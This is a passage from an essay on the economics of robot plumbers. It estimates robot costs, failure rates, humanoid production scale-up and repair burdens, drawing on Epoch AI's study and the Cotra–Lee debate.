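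A robot that fails on only 1% of jobs could cost up to about $61,000 and still match the plumber on cost. On the experience curve above, the price of a $130,000 robot falls to that level after about 10,000 have been built if the learning rate is 20%, or about 140,000 if it is 10%. The industry shipped 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, so it could build either number within a few years once a suitable design exists. Bain's forecast that robots will rival the cost of human labour by about 2030 is plausible for the hardware, but hardware prices aren't enough to judge whether it is plausible for repairs.

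Robots could undercut plumbers much more easily on installation in new buildings. Suppose a plumber fits a new valve in half an hour, for $22, with no travel between valves. The robot takes three times as long and still gets one in ten wrong, but the pressure test catches the bad joint, which costs $50 to fix. Each valve then costs $18 with the $20,000 robot and $54 with the $130,000 robot. In the old kitchen, the $20,000 robot would cost twice as much as the plumber, even with the same failure rate.

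Even a successful repair robot might not make plumbing much cheaper for the customer. If a firm charges $300 for a visit that costs it $126, the other $174 covers overheads and profit. A robot that cut the $126 to $81 would let the firm charge $255, a saving of 15%. Larger savings would have to come from overheads, for example if AI also handled the phone calls and scheduling, or if the robots worked through the night on jobs that weren't urgent.

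### How many robots factories could build

Even if robots cost less than plumbers, the number of robots available will limit how many repairs they can take over. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They distrust that trend because it starts from very low output and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robot dogs, which customers already use for inspection and security, has doubled every ten months.

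They then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough for demand to be practically unlimited. In past emergencies, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, the yearly growth multiple of comparable products rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for instance, had been multiplying by 1.25 a year before mobilisation for the Second World War, and multiplied by 2.8 a year during it. Even with government funding, the American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from nearly nothing.

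New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though a company could convert an old car plant in six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Most parts would not limit production. Factories already make 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The main limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of one type and 2 million of another each year, and a typical humanoid in the study uses six of the first and four of the second. Either supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer went into one.

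Tesla's new production line alone is meant to produce twice that many robots. Tesla's robot uses custom gears, and Lambert reports that a Tesla engineer called their reliability an unsolved problem, along with the hands. According to Denain and Rivière, complex hands could triple the number of reducers in a robot, or increase it even more, and the small reducers for fingers may need different production lines. A robot with simple grippers would not need these extra reducers, but it might not be able to turn a nut behind a basin. A humanoid with hands good enough for plumbing could therefore be one of the slower models to mass-produce.

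If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think the industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Their estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, without robots building robots or far-better-than-human AI directing the work. AI has advanced quickly since they published the estimate in April, so the upper part of the range deserves somewhat more weight than they gave it.

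American plumbers, electricians and general maintenance workers hold just under 3 million jobs. A robot that works at a third of a person's speed but for three times as many hours would do about as much as one of them, so the three occupations could use roughly 3 million robots at most. The world could build that many in one to two years at the rate the study calls clearly achievable. Employers in warehousing, farming and the rest of the world would also want robots, probably first, because their work is easier. Limited production might therefore delay wide use in the American trades by several years after the robots were good enough, but probably not by several decades.

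### Lee and Cotra on what follows a working prototype

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a longer wait. In Cotra and Lee, a debate about self-sufficient AI, he estimates that it will take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body to "100 million or a billion cost-effective, easy-to-repair robots". He thinks that period has not started yet, because today's humanoids are nowhere near as good with their hands as people are.

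Lee's main example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. Six years before the debate, he had watched them at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked and seemed to need no technical breakthrough. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, which Lee attributes to some mixture of reliability, repairs, human labour and low profits.

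Ajeya Cotra replied that factories already make humanoids by the thousand, and that the robots are probably limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful, and the current manufacturing trend would continue. She asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate that trend if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee largely agreed about manufacturing, where costs fall along a predictable learning curve once production is under way, but he had doubts about repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn down won't be economical, however cheaply the company can make it.

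Denain and Rivière seem to disagree with Lee less about how fast factories can expand than about when to start counting. If output doubled every year from 16,000 in 2025, cumulative production would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040, 12 and 15 years after the start and well within Lee's range. Denain and Rivière's scenario is faster. If output reached 1.5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, cumulative production would pass 100 million between the end of 2033 and the middle of 2036, roughly six to nine years after the jump in demand.

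Lee's figure is also larger than the trades require. Replacing most human labour might take hundreds of millions of robots, but 3 million would be plenty for American plumbing, electrical and maintenance work. At a yearly doubling from 16,000, the total passes 3 million in 2032. His argument does cast doubt on the 6,000-hour working life. If a robot works 40 hours a week, breaks down once a week and costs $500 to repair each time, repairs add $12.50 to every hour it works, more than the hourly cost of the $20,000 machine. Three million such robots would need about 156 million repairs a year.
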